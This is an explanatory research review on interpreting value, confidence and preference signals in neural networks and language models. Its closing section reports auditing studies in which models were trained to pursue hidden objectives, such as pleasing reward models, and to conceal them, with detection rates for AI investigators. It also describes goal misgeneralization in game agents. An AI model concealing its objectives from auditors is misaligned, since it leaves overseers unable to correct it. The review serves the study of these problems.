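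This direction, unlike the value axis, changes choices when researchers apply it to the options in the user's text. It is less clear whether it represents how much the model favours a task. Gilg and colleagues could steer the evil character into choosing harmless tasks, which shouldn't happen if steering made the model follow its persona instructions more closely. They accept that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out. Asking Gemma which task it would rather drop would help. It should name the steered task again if steering only makes a task stand out, but the other task if steering makes the steered one more attractive.

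The signal could also be general positivity, with the persona determining what counts as positive. The probe was trained only on choices between tasks, yet it separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When the prompt told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the order reversed, so the vector doesn't track truth itself. It may track whatever is good for the character being played, even when there is no choice to make. Confidence could also contribute, since a false answer is usually a failed one. Testing the vector on easy tasks that the model avoids and hard tasks that it prefers would separate these two explanations.

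### The functional welfare axis

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov tried to find out what reward alone does to a model. They define functional welfare as an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. They trained language models to move through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. A ruler brought reward, a card index brought punishment, and a receipt marked ordinary ground. They repeated the experiment with the emoji swapped to check that the pictures didn't matter.

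After training, Han and colleagues averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile and built one vector for reward and one for punishment. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, express more doubt and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also worked in copies that had not been trained on the maze, so they conclude that training used a direction that already existed. The effects largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so training can use this direction without a reward signal.

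They also report that the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests a single scale from bad to good. The way they built the vectors accounts for some of this. In *How's it going*, Han's summary of the work, a commenter points out that each vector subtracts a pool that includes the other outcome:

v(reward) = A(reward) − ½[A(punishment) + A(neutral)]

v(punishment) = A(punishment) − ½[A(reward) + A(neutral)]

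Here A is the average activation for each outcome. If the three averages form an equilateral triangle, the two vectors meet at 120 degrees and their cosine is −0.5 (where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). A cosine of −0.5 can therefore arise even if the activations don't encode a scale from bad to good. Subtracting only the neutral average is a fairer test, because the same triangle would then give a cosine of +0.5. Han replied that the vectors are still opposed under that test, which is much better evidence of such a scale.

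The arithmetic also helps interpret an outside replication. Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, reports cosines of −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, −0.54 for Qwen3-4B and +0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B, which never mastered the maze. The Qwen3-4B cosine is close to what three equally distinct outcomes would give. The Qwen3-14B cosine is much more negative, and it was +0.15 early in training, so the opposition developed as the model learned.

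The axis resembles confidence in that it scores higher on correct answers to maths and general-knowledge questions. Han argues that it must track more than confidence, because correct answers still score higher when confidence is similar. This argument depends on how well the measure of confidence captures the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in two groups of answers, but its internal confidence is 90% for one group and 70% for the other. A direction that represented only internal confidence would still separate right answers from wrong ones among those reported at 80%.

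The signal doesn't seem to be a preference for the rewarded object. Han told the commenter that he did not think the trained models "like" the ruler outside the maze, though he had not tested this rigorously. He also did not know whether the axis tracks a run's total reward, as a value signal would have to. Africa lists the rewards as +20 for the ruler, −10 for the card index and −0.1 for each ordinary step. Lowering the ruler's reward from +20 to +5 would show whether the axis responds to the size of the reward or only to success.

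*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* argues that the axis conflates tracking success with reacting to failure. Refusing a harmless request is a reaction and doesn't estimate how a task is going. A direction for something like low mood could produce the refusals, the doubt and the gloomy self-descriptions without containing such an estimate. That reading is hard to dismiss because Han and colleagues also found that, after training, positive and negative emotion concepts lined up along the axis.

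### Hidden valence

Steering usually changes what a model writes, and the model then reads its own words. If those words are cheerful, a later choice may depend on them rather than on any internal state. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this problem by altering the model's cache while leaving the text unchanged. The cache stores some of the numbers the model computes at each token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens.

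The researchers built their vector from short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. They subtracted the average activation for the unpleasant passages from the average for the pleasant ones, then removed the main directions along which neutral text varies. Next, with no steering, a model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the same text through the model again, adding the vector only during the turns about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

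In OLMo-2-32B, positive steering moved the choice towards the steered zone and negative steering moved it away, with larger effects at higher doses. Steering along random directions, or along directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow, had much less effect. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed. If steering had only made one zone's name easier to repeat, it would have moved both answers the same way.

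Two of the seven models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect. Gemma tended to turn away from a steered zone whether the steering was positive or negative. Qwen3-32B showed an effect only with the question about avoiding.

Confidence is an unlikely explanation, because the model had no task to succeed at. A preference based on the model's own experience is also unlikely, because steering on passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's choice about as much as steering on passages about its own visits (ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested). Steering also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, by at least as much as it changed their own choices. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steered state becomes a property of the place, available to anyone who chooses. General positivity fits these results well,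 because the steering makes a zone seem pleasant and the model predicts that anyone would prefer a pleasant zone.

The comparison of training stages shows that a vector can represent positivity without having much effect on choice. The vector was almost the same in OLMo before and after the stages that turn it into an assistant, but it hardly affected choice in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Most of the effect appeared during DPO, a form of preference training, which apparently connected an existing direction for pleasant and unpleasant content to the model's choices.

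In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo a tool that could remove steering. OLMo used it on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with about 7% under random steering and 4 to 5% under positive steering. It gave itself positive steering in 13.5% of conversations, which was not significantly more than the 10% in which it tried the tool without having experienced any. Its use of the tool under negative steering looks more like a preference about its own state, but the text was no longer fixed, so OLMo could have reset itself because it read its own gloomy replies.

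### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They then asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as used in chess.

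Several emotion vectors predicted these ratings. Activation along the "blissful" vector, measured at the words describing an activity, correlated with the activity's rating at 0.71, and activation along "hostile" correlated at −0.74. Steering those words with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities start with equal ratings, a gain of 212 points means the model picks the steered one about 77% of the time, and a loss of 303 means it does so about 15% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that better predicted the model's choices also tended to change them more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

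This evidence links general positivity to preference but doesn't show that they are the same. Sofroniew and colleagues steered several layers at half the typical activation size, yet moved choices less than Gilg and colleagues did in Gemma by steering one layer at 6%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that a direction built from choices controls choices more efficiently than one built from emotional stories.

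The emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting record of the assistant's own emotional state in them. The vectors also respond to more than cheerful words. When a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000, though the rest of the message was identical.

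General positivity may be more than one signal. The main component of the 171 vectors runs from fear to joy and accounts for only 26% of the variation among them. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that three small models process good and bad news at different depths. Venkatesh replaced activations from a neutral sentence with activations from a sentence containing good or bad news, one layer at a time. The effect peaked 53 to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14 to 27% for bad news. But the paper defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in a positivity score. Bad news lowers that score, so unless the calculation ignores the sign of the change, the maximum marks the layer where bad news lowered the score least.

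### Which findings separate the four

| Finding | What it separates | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The value axis doesn't affect choice when added to an option in the user's text, but the boundary axis does | Confidence from preference | Small effect, ten words, one model |
| The value axis favours "yes" to "correct?" and "no" to "incorrect?" | Confidence from agreeableness | The axis also reacts to renamed variables |
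| The preference vector scores harmful tasks higher under an evil persona | Preference from a fixed liking for pleasant content | The sign flips only in Gemma, at the end of the reply |
| The hidden-valence vector exists in the base model but hardly affects choice there | General positivity from preference | One family of models |
| Steering Maya's visits moves choices as much as steering the model's own | A pleasant place from the model's own experience | Three models |
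| The welfare axis separates right from wrong answers given with similar confidence | Measured confidence from something further | The measure of confidence may be rough |
| None | Value from confidence | Needs rewards of different sizes |

The last row matters most for anyone looking for value in the sense of expected reward. The reward for success never varied in the guessing games or the maths problems, and the preference experiments involved choices but no reward. A direction that tracks the chance of success but not the size of the reward would therefore pass every test in the table.

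More correlations are unlikely to show whether a signal represents value, confidence, preference or general positivity. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) used several independent measures of how good or bad language models find their experiences, and found that the measures agree more as models get larger. If preference, positivity and reported mood become more correlated, ordinary conversations will contain fewer cases where they differ, and researchers will have to construct such cases deliberately.

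### Has anyone compared the directions in one model?

Nobody appears to have compared all five directions in one model, but there are partial comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compared the value and boundary axes in Qwen3-8B, and Han and colleagues measured how emotion concepts fall along the welfare axis. Africa has published both welfare vectors and 171 emotion vectors for the same Qwen3-4B, so anyone can now compare the two sets. Jiang and colleagues describe the welfare axis as related to theirs because steering along either one has similar effects, but similar effects don't show that two directions are the same.

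Two of the papers tested Gemma-3-27B, and their results look contradictory. The preference vector gave almost complete control over the model's choices, while hidden valence had no robust effect. But the papers used different procedures as well as different vectors. Gilg and colleagues steered the options at the moment of choice, whereas Berg and Kaiser steered earlier passages and then stopped steering. Running the preference vector through the two-zone experiment would show whether the vector or the procedure explains the different results.

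Directions that overlap can also produce each other's effects. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, pushing activity along one moves it half as far along the other. Backtracking might depend only on a confidence direction, for example, and still change when someone steers with positivity. With both directions in the same layer of one model, a researcher can remove the overlap:

a′ = a − (a · b)b

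Here a and b are directions of length 1, and a′ is the part of a that is orthogonal to b. If a is the value axis and b is general positivity, steering with a′ would show whether the value axis still changes backtracking after the positivity it shares with b is removed.

A low cosine between two directions would not by itself show that they represent different things. In a layer of 4,096 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even 0.2 would be a real overlap. Two directions at right angles can also carry the same information. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to each other that all predicted Gemma's preferences.

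## What do ablation, steering and stimulation establish?

Changing some activity can show that it affects behaviour, but may not show what it represents, because switching signals with different contents on or off can have the same effect. A famous dopamine experiment has this weakness, and a later one shows how to avoid it.

### Undoing blocking with a laser

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward. They taught rats that a sound meant sugar water. For four more days, a flashing light came on with the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water. In one group, the researchers used a laser to activate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area whenever the sugar water arrived.

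The next day they presented the light alone. On the first trial, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than rats that had received the laser between trials, or rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055). In other experiments, stimulation also kept rats responding for longer when water replaced the sugar or when nothing came.

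Dopamine activity at the time of reward can therefore cause learning. The prediction-error account predicts this, but so do several others:

| What the artificial burst does | Why the rat learns about the light |
|---|---|
| Acts as a prediction error | The error at the sugar is no longer zero, so the light gains value |
| Acts as extra reward | The rat gets more than it expected, so its brain computes a positive error |
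| Raises causal weights, as in ANCCR | The light comes to count as a cause of reward |
| Links events without giving them value | The rat associates the light with sugar and goes to the port to get it |

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* raises the last possibility. In its three experiments, dopamine stimulation made cues become associated with whatever followed them, whether a reward or a neutral cue, but did not give the cues value. Even the learning-rate account of Coddington and colleagues could still hold if blocking was incomplete, because the stimulation could multiply the remaining prediction error.

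Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation added reward by pairing it with one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

*Rewarding Value or Prediction Error* (Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues, 2022) tested the same explanation by stimulating dopamine neurons in both stages of a blocking experiment. If the burst is part of the reward, rats should learn to expect it in the first stage, and the new cue should be blocked in the second. Instead, the rats responded about as much to the new cue as to an unblocked control cue (p = 0.916). Three comparison groups, which got no effective stimulation or got it at other times, responded less to the new cue than to the control cue.

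This is good evidence against extra reward, but it also restricts what kind of error the burst can be. If the laser simply adds an amount s to the natural error, then

δ = r + s − V

This is also the error for a reward of size r + s. V would rise until δ reached zero, and the new cue would be blocked after all. The two explanations differ only if the laser overrides the natural signal, so that the rat's expectations can't cancel the burst.

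### Separating a prediction from an error

When a cue appears, prediction and prediction error are hard to tell apart even in principle, because if value was zero beforehand, the error is V(cue) − 0, which equals the cue's value. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes how Maes and colleagues (2020) approached this problem by suppressing dopamine neurons instead of stimulating them.

The researchers first taught rats that a visual cue, A, meant food. They then played a new sound, C, before A, without giving any food. Rats usually start responding to C as well, an effect called second-order conditioning. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at the start of A, the rats learned less about C than about another sound, D, which also came before A but without suppression at that moment.

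Both hypotheses predict that C gains no value when the laser suppresses the dopamine burst at A. Learning about C depends on the error when A appears, V(A) − V(C). If the burst is that error, the laser removes it directly. If the burst is the prediction V(A), the laser removes the value the brain needs to compute the error.

So Maes and colleagues also tested blocking in the same rats. They presented A together with a new sound, X, and then gave food. Learning about X depends on the error when the food arrives, r − V(A). If the food is worth 1 and the rat fully expects it, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and X is blocked. If the signal suppressed at the start of A were a prediction, the rat would not expect the food, so the error would be 1 − 0 = 1 and the rat would learn about X. If the signal were an error, suppressing it would leave V(A) intact and X would stay blocked.

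| Content of the burst at A | Effect of suppression on learning about C | Effect on learning about X |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Prevents it | Allows it |
| Prediction error | Prevents it | None, X stays blocked |
| *Measured in 16 rats* | *Reduced it* | *None detected* |

The rats responded no more to X than to Y, a sound played with A but without the suppression (p = 0.48). The same laser pattern had impaired second-order conditioning in the same animals, so the lack of a difference is unlikely to mean that the laser didn't work.

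The two tests together distinguish a prediction from an error, but they don't show that the error is about value. ANCCR might predict the same pattern. Under ANCCR, without the dopamine response to A, the animal might no longer treat A as an event whose causes are worth learning, but it would keep the stored association between A and food. A simulation would have to confirm this.

### What zeroing removes

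In a trained network, ablation often sets an activation to zero, which may be a very unnatural value. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few activations that are far larger than the rest and vary little between inputs. In two Llama 2 models, setting them to zero at a single layer ruined performance, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that tokens with these activations keep a very similar pattern across layers, even for diverse inputs.

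Any activation can be split into two parts:

activation = average + deviation from the average

Suppose an activation averages 100 and usually varies by about 1. Only the deviation from that average can carry information about the current input, including a value estimate, which has to change with the situation. Setting the activation to its average removes the deviation. Setting it to zero also removes a constant that later layers may need, and moves the activation about a hundred times further than it normally varies. Xu and Yuksekgonul zeroed their value neurons, so the informative comparison is with the same neurons held at their averages.

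An activation's size alone doesn't predict how much damage removing it will do. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing massive activations badly harmed some models and hardly affected others, with no clear way to tell which in advance. The number of components removed isn't a good measure of an ablation's strength either. In *House of Cards* (2024), removing the weights linked to the five largest activations in one layer did much more harm than removing all the other weights in the same matrices, although there were several thousand times as many of the others.

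The result of an ablation can also depend on what value replaces the original activation and how harm is measured. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) studied neurons that seemed specific to particular languages. Setting them to zero made the models clearly worse at predicting text, but their task scores did not fall correspondingly. Setting them to a low value from their usual range did lower the scores. An ablation that does no harm doesn't show that the ablated part was unused, because another part of the network may take over.

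### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Patching replaces some of a network's activity with what the network computed for another input, which avoids arbitrary values. Researchers can patch a whole layer or only the part along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching one direction can produce the expected output through a route that the network does not normally use.

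Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Now suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activity from a run with input 5.

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
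|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, spreading the difference in h₁ across both units switches on h₂. The output is what we would expect if the direction carried the input, even though the third unit still holds the old value.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In the task, two people go to a shop, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. The researchers looked for activity that records which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. Each percentage is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that the patch removed. A value above 100%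 means the preference reversed on average.

| Place in the network | Patching everything there | Patching the learned direction | The same, without the part that later weights ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units inside layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Activations passed on by layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the first row, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the second row looks like a genuine representation.

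Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that these are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They also noted that patching the first direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of nearly half the model's preference important, because several components usually contribute to such a task.

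Wu and colleagues also argued that the test in the last column rejects good directions. When they removed the ignored part of h₃ in the toy network, patching the remainder raised the output only from 1 to 1.8. But they didn't rescale the remainder to length 1, which made the patch smaller. With rescaling, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because only one line in this network affects the output, and removing the ignored part of either direction leaves that line. So the toy network can be used to explain the illusion, but not to check whether the test detects it. The test is more informative in GPT-2's layer, where many more directions affect the output.

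Whether the effect is an illusion depends on the claim. A dormant route may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but the claim that the model uses a value estimate requires a route that operates in ordinary runs.

### Hidden routes and oversized effects

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common intervention methods push activity outside its natural distribution. This can happen even when each coordinate has a normal value. Suppose natural activity lies within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

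In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such routes in four language models to find out how often searches use them. The routes were inactive on every test prompt. When DAS searched for a direction that controlled the choice between "he" and "she", 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted routes, provided the routes drove individual neurons outside their normal range. On this task, two common measures of the distance between patched and natural activity were worse than guessing at telling these successes from genuine ones, because the patched activity was often closer to natural activity when the success came through a planted route.

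A better test, by Liu and Chen, limited each later neuron to the range it showed in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test worked well unless the planted route kept every neuron within its range and made only the combination of their activations abnormal.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods failed this test. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task failed when the researchers kept DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the main directions of variation. So hidden routes probably don't explain most ordinary patching results, but the test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted routes within the normal range.

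Training a direction to have a large effect creates another problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of one part + effect of the rest

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. By this rule, the rest of GPT-2's hidden layer in the table above would contribute about −8 − 46.7 = −55%. In a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned direction moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as patching the entire final state did. Across their experiments, they removed most of the excess by training the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects.

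This training incentive doesn't apply to directions built by subtracting averages, like the value axis. However, picking the layer and strength with the largest effect can still inflate the result.

### Controls that make an intervention informative

The first requirement is a comparison with interventions of the same size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with three controls: random directions of the same length, directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions scaled to disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. The real directions shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three controls were near zero. The last control is especially useful for ablations because it matches the general damage, not just the size.

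Random directions are not enough, because a network may be insensitive to most of them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards a task with directions of equal length. The numbers are normalised effects:

| Steering direction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Other structured directions | At most 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
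| Random direction | At most 0.085 | 0.175 |

The effect in Qwen isn't specific to the task, but showing this required comparing it with the effects of other structured directions, not only a random one. For a proposed value direction, the matched comparisons should include directions for confidence, general positivity and surprise.

The strength of an intervention should stay within the natural range. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied features by up to 15. In Liu and Chen's tests, even directions learned before a hidden route was planted could activate one when applied at up to four times normal strength. On the pronoun task in two Pythia models, such routes dominated 39 to 63% of the successes. Dopamine experiments have the same problem, so Coddington and colleagues matched their stimulation to natural responses. Checking each activation separately is not enough on its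 own, because ordinary values can still form an unnatural combination.

Researchers should also state the expected effect in advance, preferably in a case where they would expect different effects depending on what the signal represents. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* kept a task the same but changed which labels stood for the answers. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. The steering had apparently pushed the models towards particular outputs instead of giving them the task.

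Finally, the prediction should cover tasks that the intervention should not affect. In the experiment by Maes and colleagues, for example, X stayed blocked. If a direction carries value and not confidence, adding it while a model considers a gamble should make the model accept the gamble more often without changing its estimate of the odds.

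## When does a value signal show that a model has a goal?

A direction that passed every test so far would show that a model estimates expected reward and uses the estimate, but not whose reward it is. In Llama's grid task, for example, the prediction errors that Demircan and colleagues found were those of the agents in the text. A model may also estimate its chances of succeeding at a task only because someone gave it the task.

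A model's behaviour is more direct evidence of a goal than its predictions are, but behaviour in a single setting is consistent with many goals.

### Three rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer what reward it could be maximising. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, of which there are many. One is useless because it gives every action zero reward, which makes every action optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that this reward therefore fits any policy, unless we assume that an agent takes all of its optimal actions at least some of the time.

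An agent that chooses with some randomness gives away more, because the odds show how strongly it favours each action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents of this kind. They proved that we can pick any value function V we like, and exactly one reward function will then produce both that V and the observed policy. In the simplest case it is

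reward(s, a) = log P(a in s) + V(s) − γ × average V(next)

where s is the situation and a the action. (V here includes a small bonus for varied choices.)

Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a study. At every step, whichever room it is in, it chooses the study 80% of the time. With γ at 0.5, each of these rewards predicts exactly that:

| What earns reward | Room with the higher value | Chance of choosing the study if no steps follow |
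|---|---|---|
| 1.39 for choosing the study, from either room | Neither | 80% |
| 2.77 for each step that starts in the study | Study, by 2.77 | 50% |
| 2.77 for entering the study, −2.77 for leaving it | Kitchen, by 2.77 | 94% |

Odds of four to one mean that the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows must be higher for choosing the study by log 4, or 1.39. A reward of 1.39 for choosing the study adds this amount immediately. A reward of 2.77 for being in the study comes later, so it is discounted to 0.5 × 2.77, or 1.39. A reward of 2.77 for entering the study comes immediately, but the robot loses 1.39 of it in discounted future value because the kitchen is the more valuable place to be, which leaves 1.39.

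Watching the robot can't distinguish these rewards while its situation stays the same. But if the robot knows that its next choice is the last, only the immediate reward counts, and the rewards predict different choices. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the same reward applies in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates, the agent's policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which two rewards produce the same policy, for several standard models of choice. For agents that choose roughly as this robot does, such rewards can differ only by a term that depends on the change of situation, as in the table, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average, or by both.

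The theorem also implies that policy and value together determine the reward, so a probe that found higher value in the study would indicate that the reward is for being there. This works only if the robot uses the value that the probe reads to choose its actions. In at least one well-studied network, the actions did not match the value estimate.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent whose goal was to reach the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was only to go right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still played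 well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent heading for the end of a level will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often agents ran into an invisible coin. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from an interest in coins.

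Small changes to training had a large effect on the agents' behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin spread over the last fifth of the level followed it wherever it was.

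These agents had a critic, so Langosco and colleagues could compare its value estimates with what the agents did. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had not learned to value the coin either. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

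Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the goal was to be at the wall. The agent was trained to get the coin, and it behaved as if its goal were to go right. Cao and colleagues' formula would not expose the mistake. Given this policy and this critic, it would return a reward for passing through the wall, just as it can return a reward for the robot leaving the more valuable kitchen.

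The result may only mean that the critic's estimates are unreliable on the far side of a wall, because levels ended at the coin during training and neither the critic nor the policy had ever learned from there. But a critic that is reliable only in familiar situations can't show what the agent will pursue in unfamiliar ones, which is what we want to know when we ask about its goal.

Another of their games shows how agents can come to pursue a means as an end. Agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In training, value would have risen with every key, so a value signal that responded to keys would have been correct, but we could not have used it to identify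 what the designers had rewarded.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compare how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, one agent went to the goal's old location. Its path had a negative log-likelihood of 14.1 if the agent was pursuing a goal and 30 under an arbitrary policy, so the path was about eight million times as likely if the agent was pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. For an agent that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the arbitrary policy. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in large environments, where it is also hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

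### Finding the cheese

The same researchers trained networks to find cheese in mazes, again with the cheese in or near one corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these networks, which had 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

With the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the point where the paths divide, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for path length. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the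 situation determines which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 × 16 activations. The researchers inspected these by eye and found 11 grids that were active at the cheese's position. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the activity in all 11 with activity from a different maze:

| Source of the replacement activity | Mazes where the network's preferred move changed |
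|---|---|
| A maze with the cheese in a different place | 40% |
| A maze with the cheese in the same place | 11% |

The comparison is well designed because both replacements disturb the network, but only one changes the information about the cheese. The researchers also set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, which often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze. They measured control by the typical probability of each correct step towards the target, which averaged 0.647 when they changed one grid and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At 0.647 per step, the network would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

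Mini and colleagues call the 11 grids a goal representation. The evidence shows that the grids represent where the cheese is and that the network uses this to choose its moves, but not that they represent how much the network favours cheese. Making a hungry rat see food in the wrong place would also redirect it, without changing how hungry it is.

Steering gave a similar result. The researchers computed a vector by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made it seek cheese less, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference, although a stronger desire for cheese should have pulled the network away from the corner more often. A vector for the corner also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the network to the corner, but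 subtracting it did not keep the network away.

The best evidence that this network pursues cheese is still its behaviour in mazes where the cheese had moved, while the internal evidence explains how the network reaches the cheese.

### Planting the answer

Both experiments used small image-based networks, but later work has mostly moved to language models. In that work, researchers have trained a behaviour or an objective into a model, hidden it from a second group, and counted how often that group recovers it. Jiang and colleagues' copies of Qwen, trained to prefer certain words, were a simple case. Neuroscientists can't run this kind of test because they can't write a known value estimate into a mouse's brain and then check whether a recording method finds it.

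In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but it concerns one model, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the objective.

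Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead of the teams, and 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B instead of the single model. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had been trained not to confess it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
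|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

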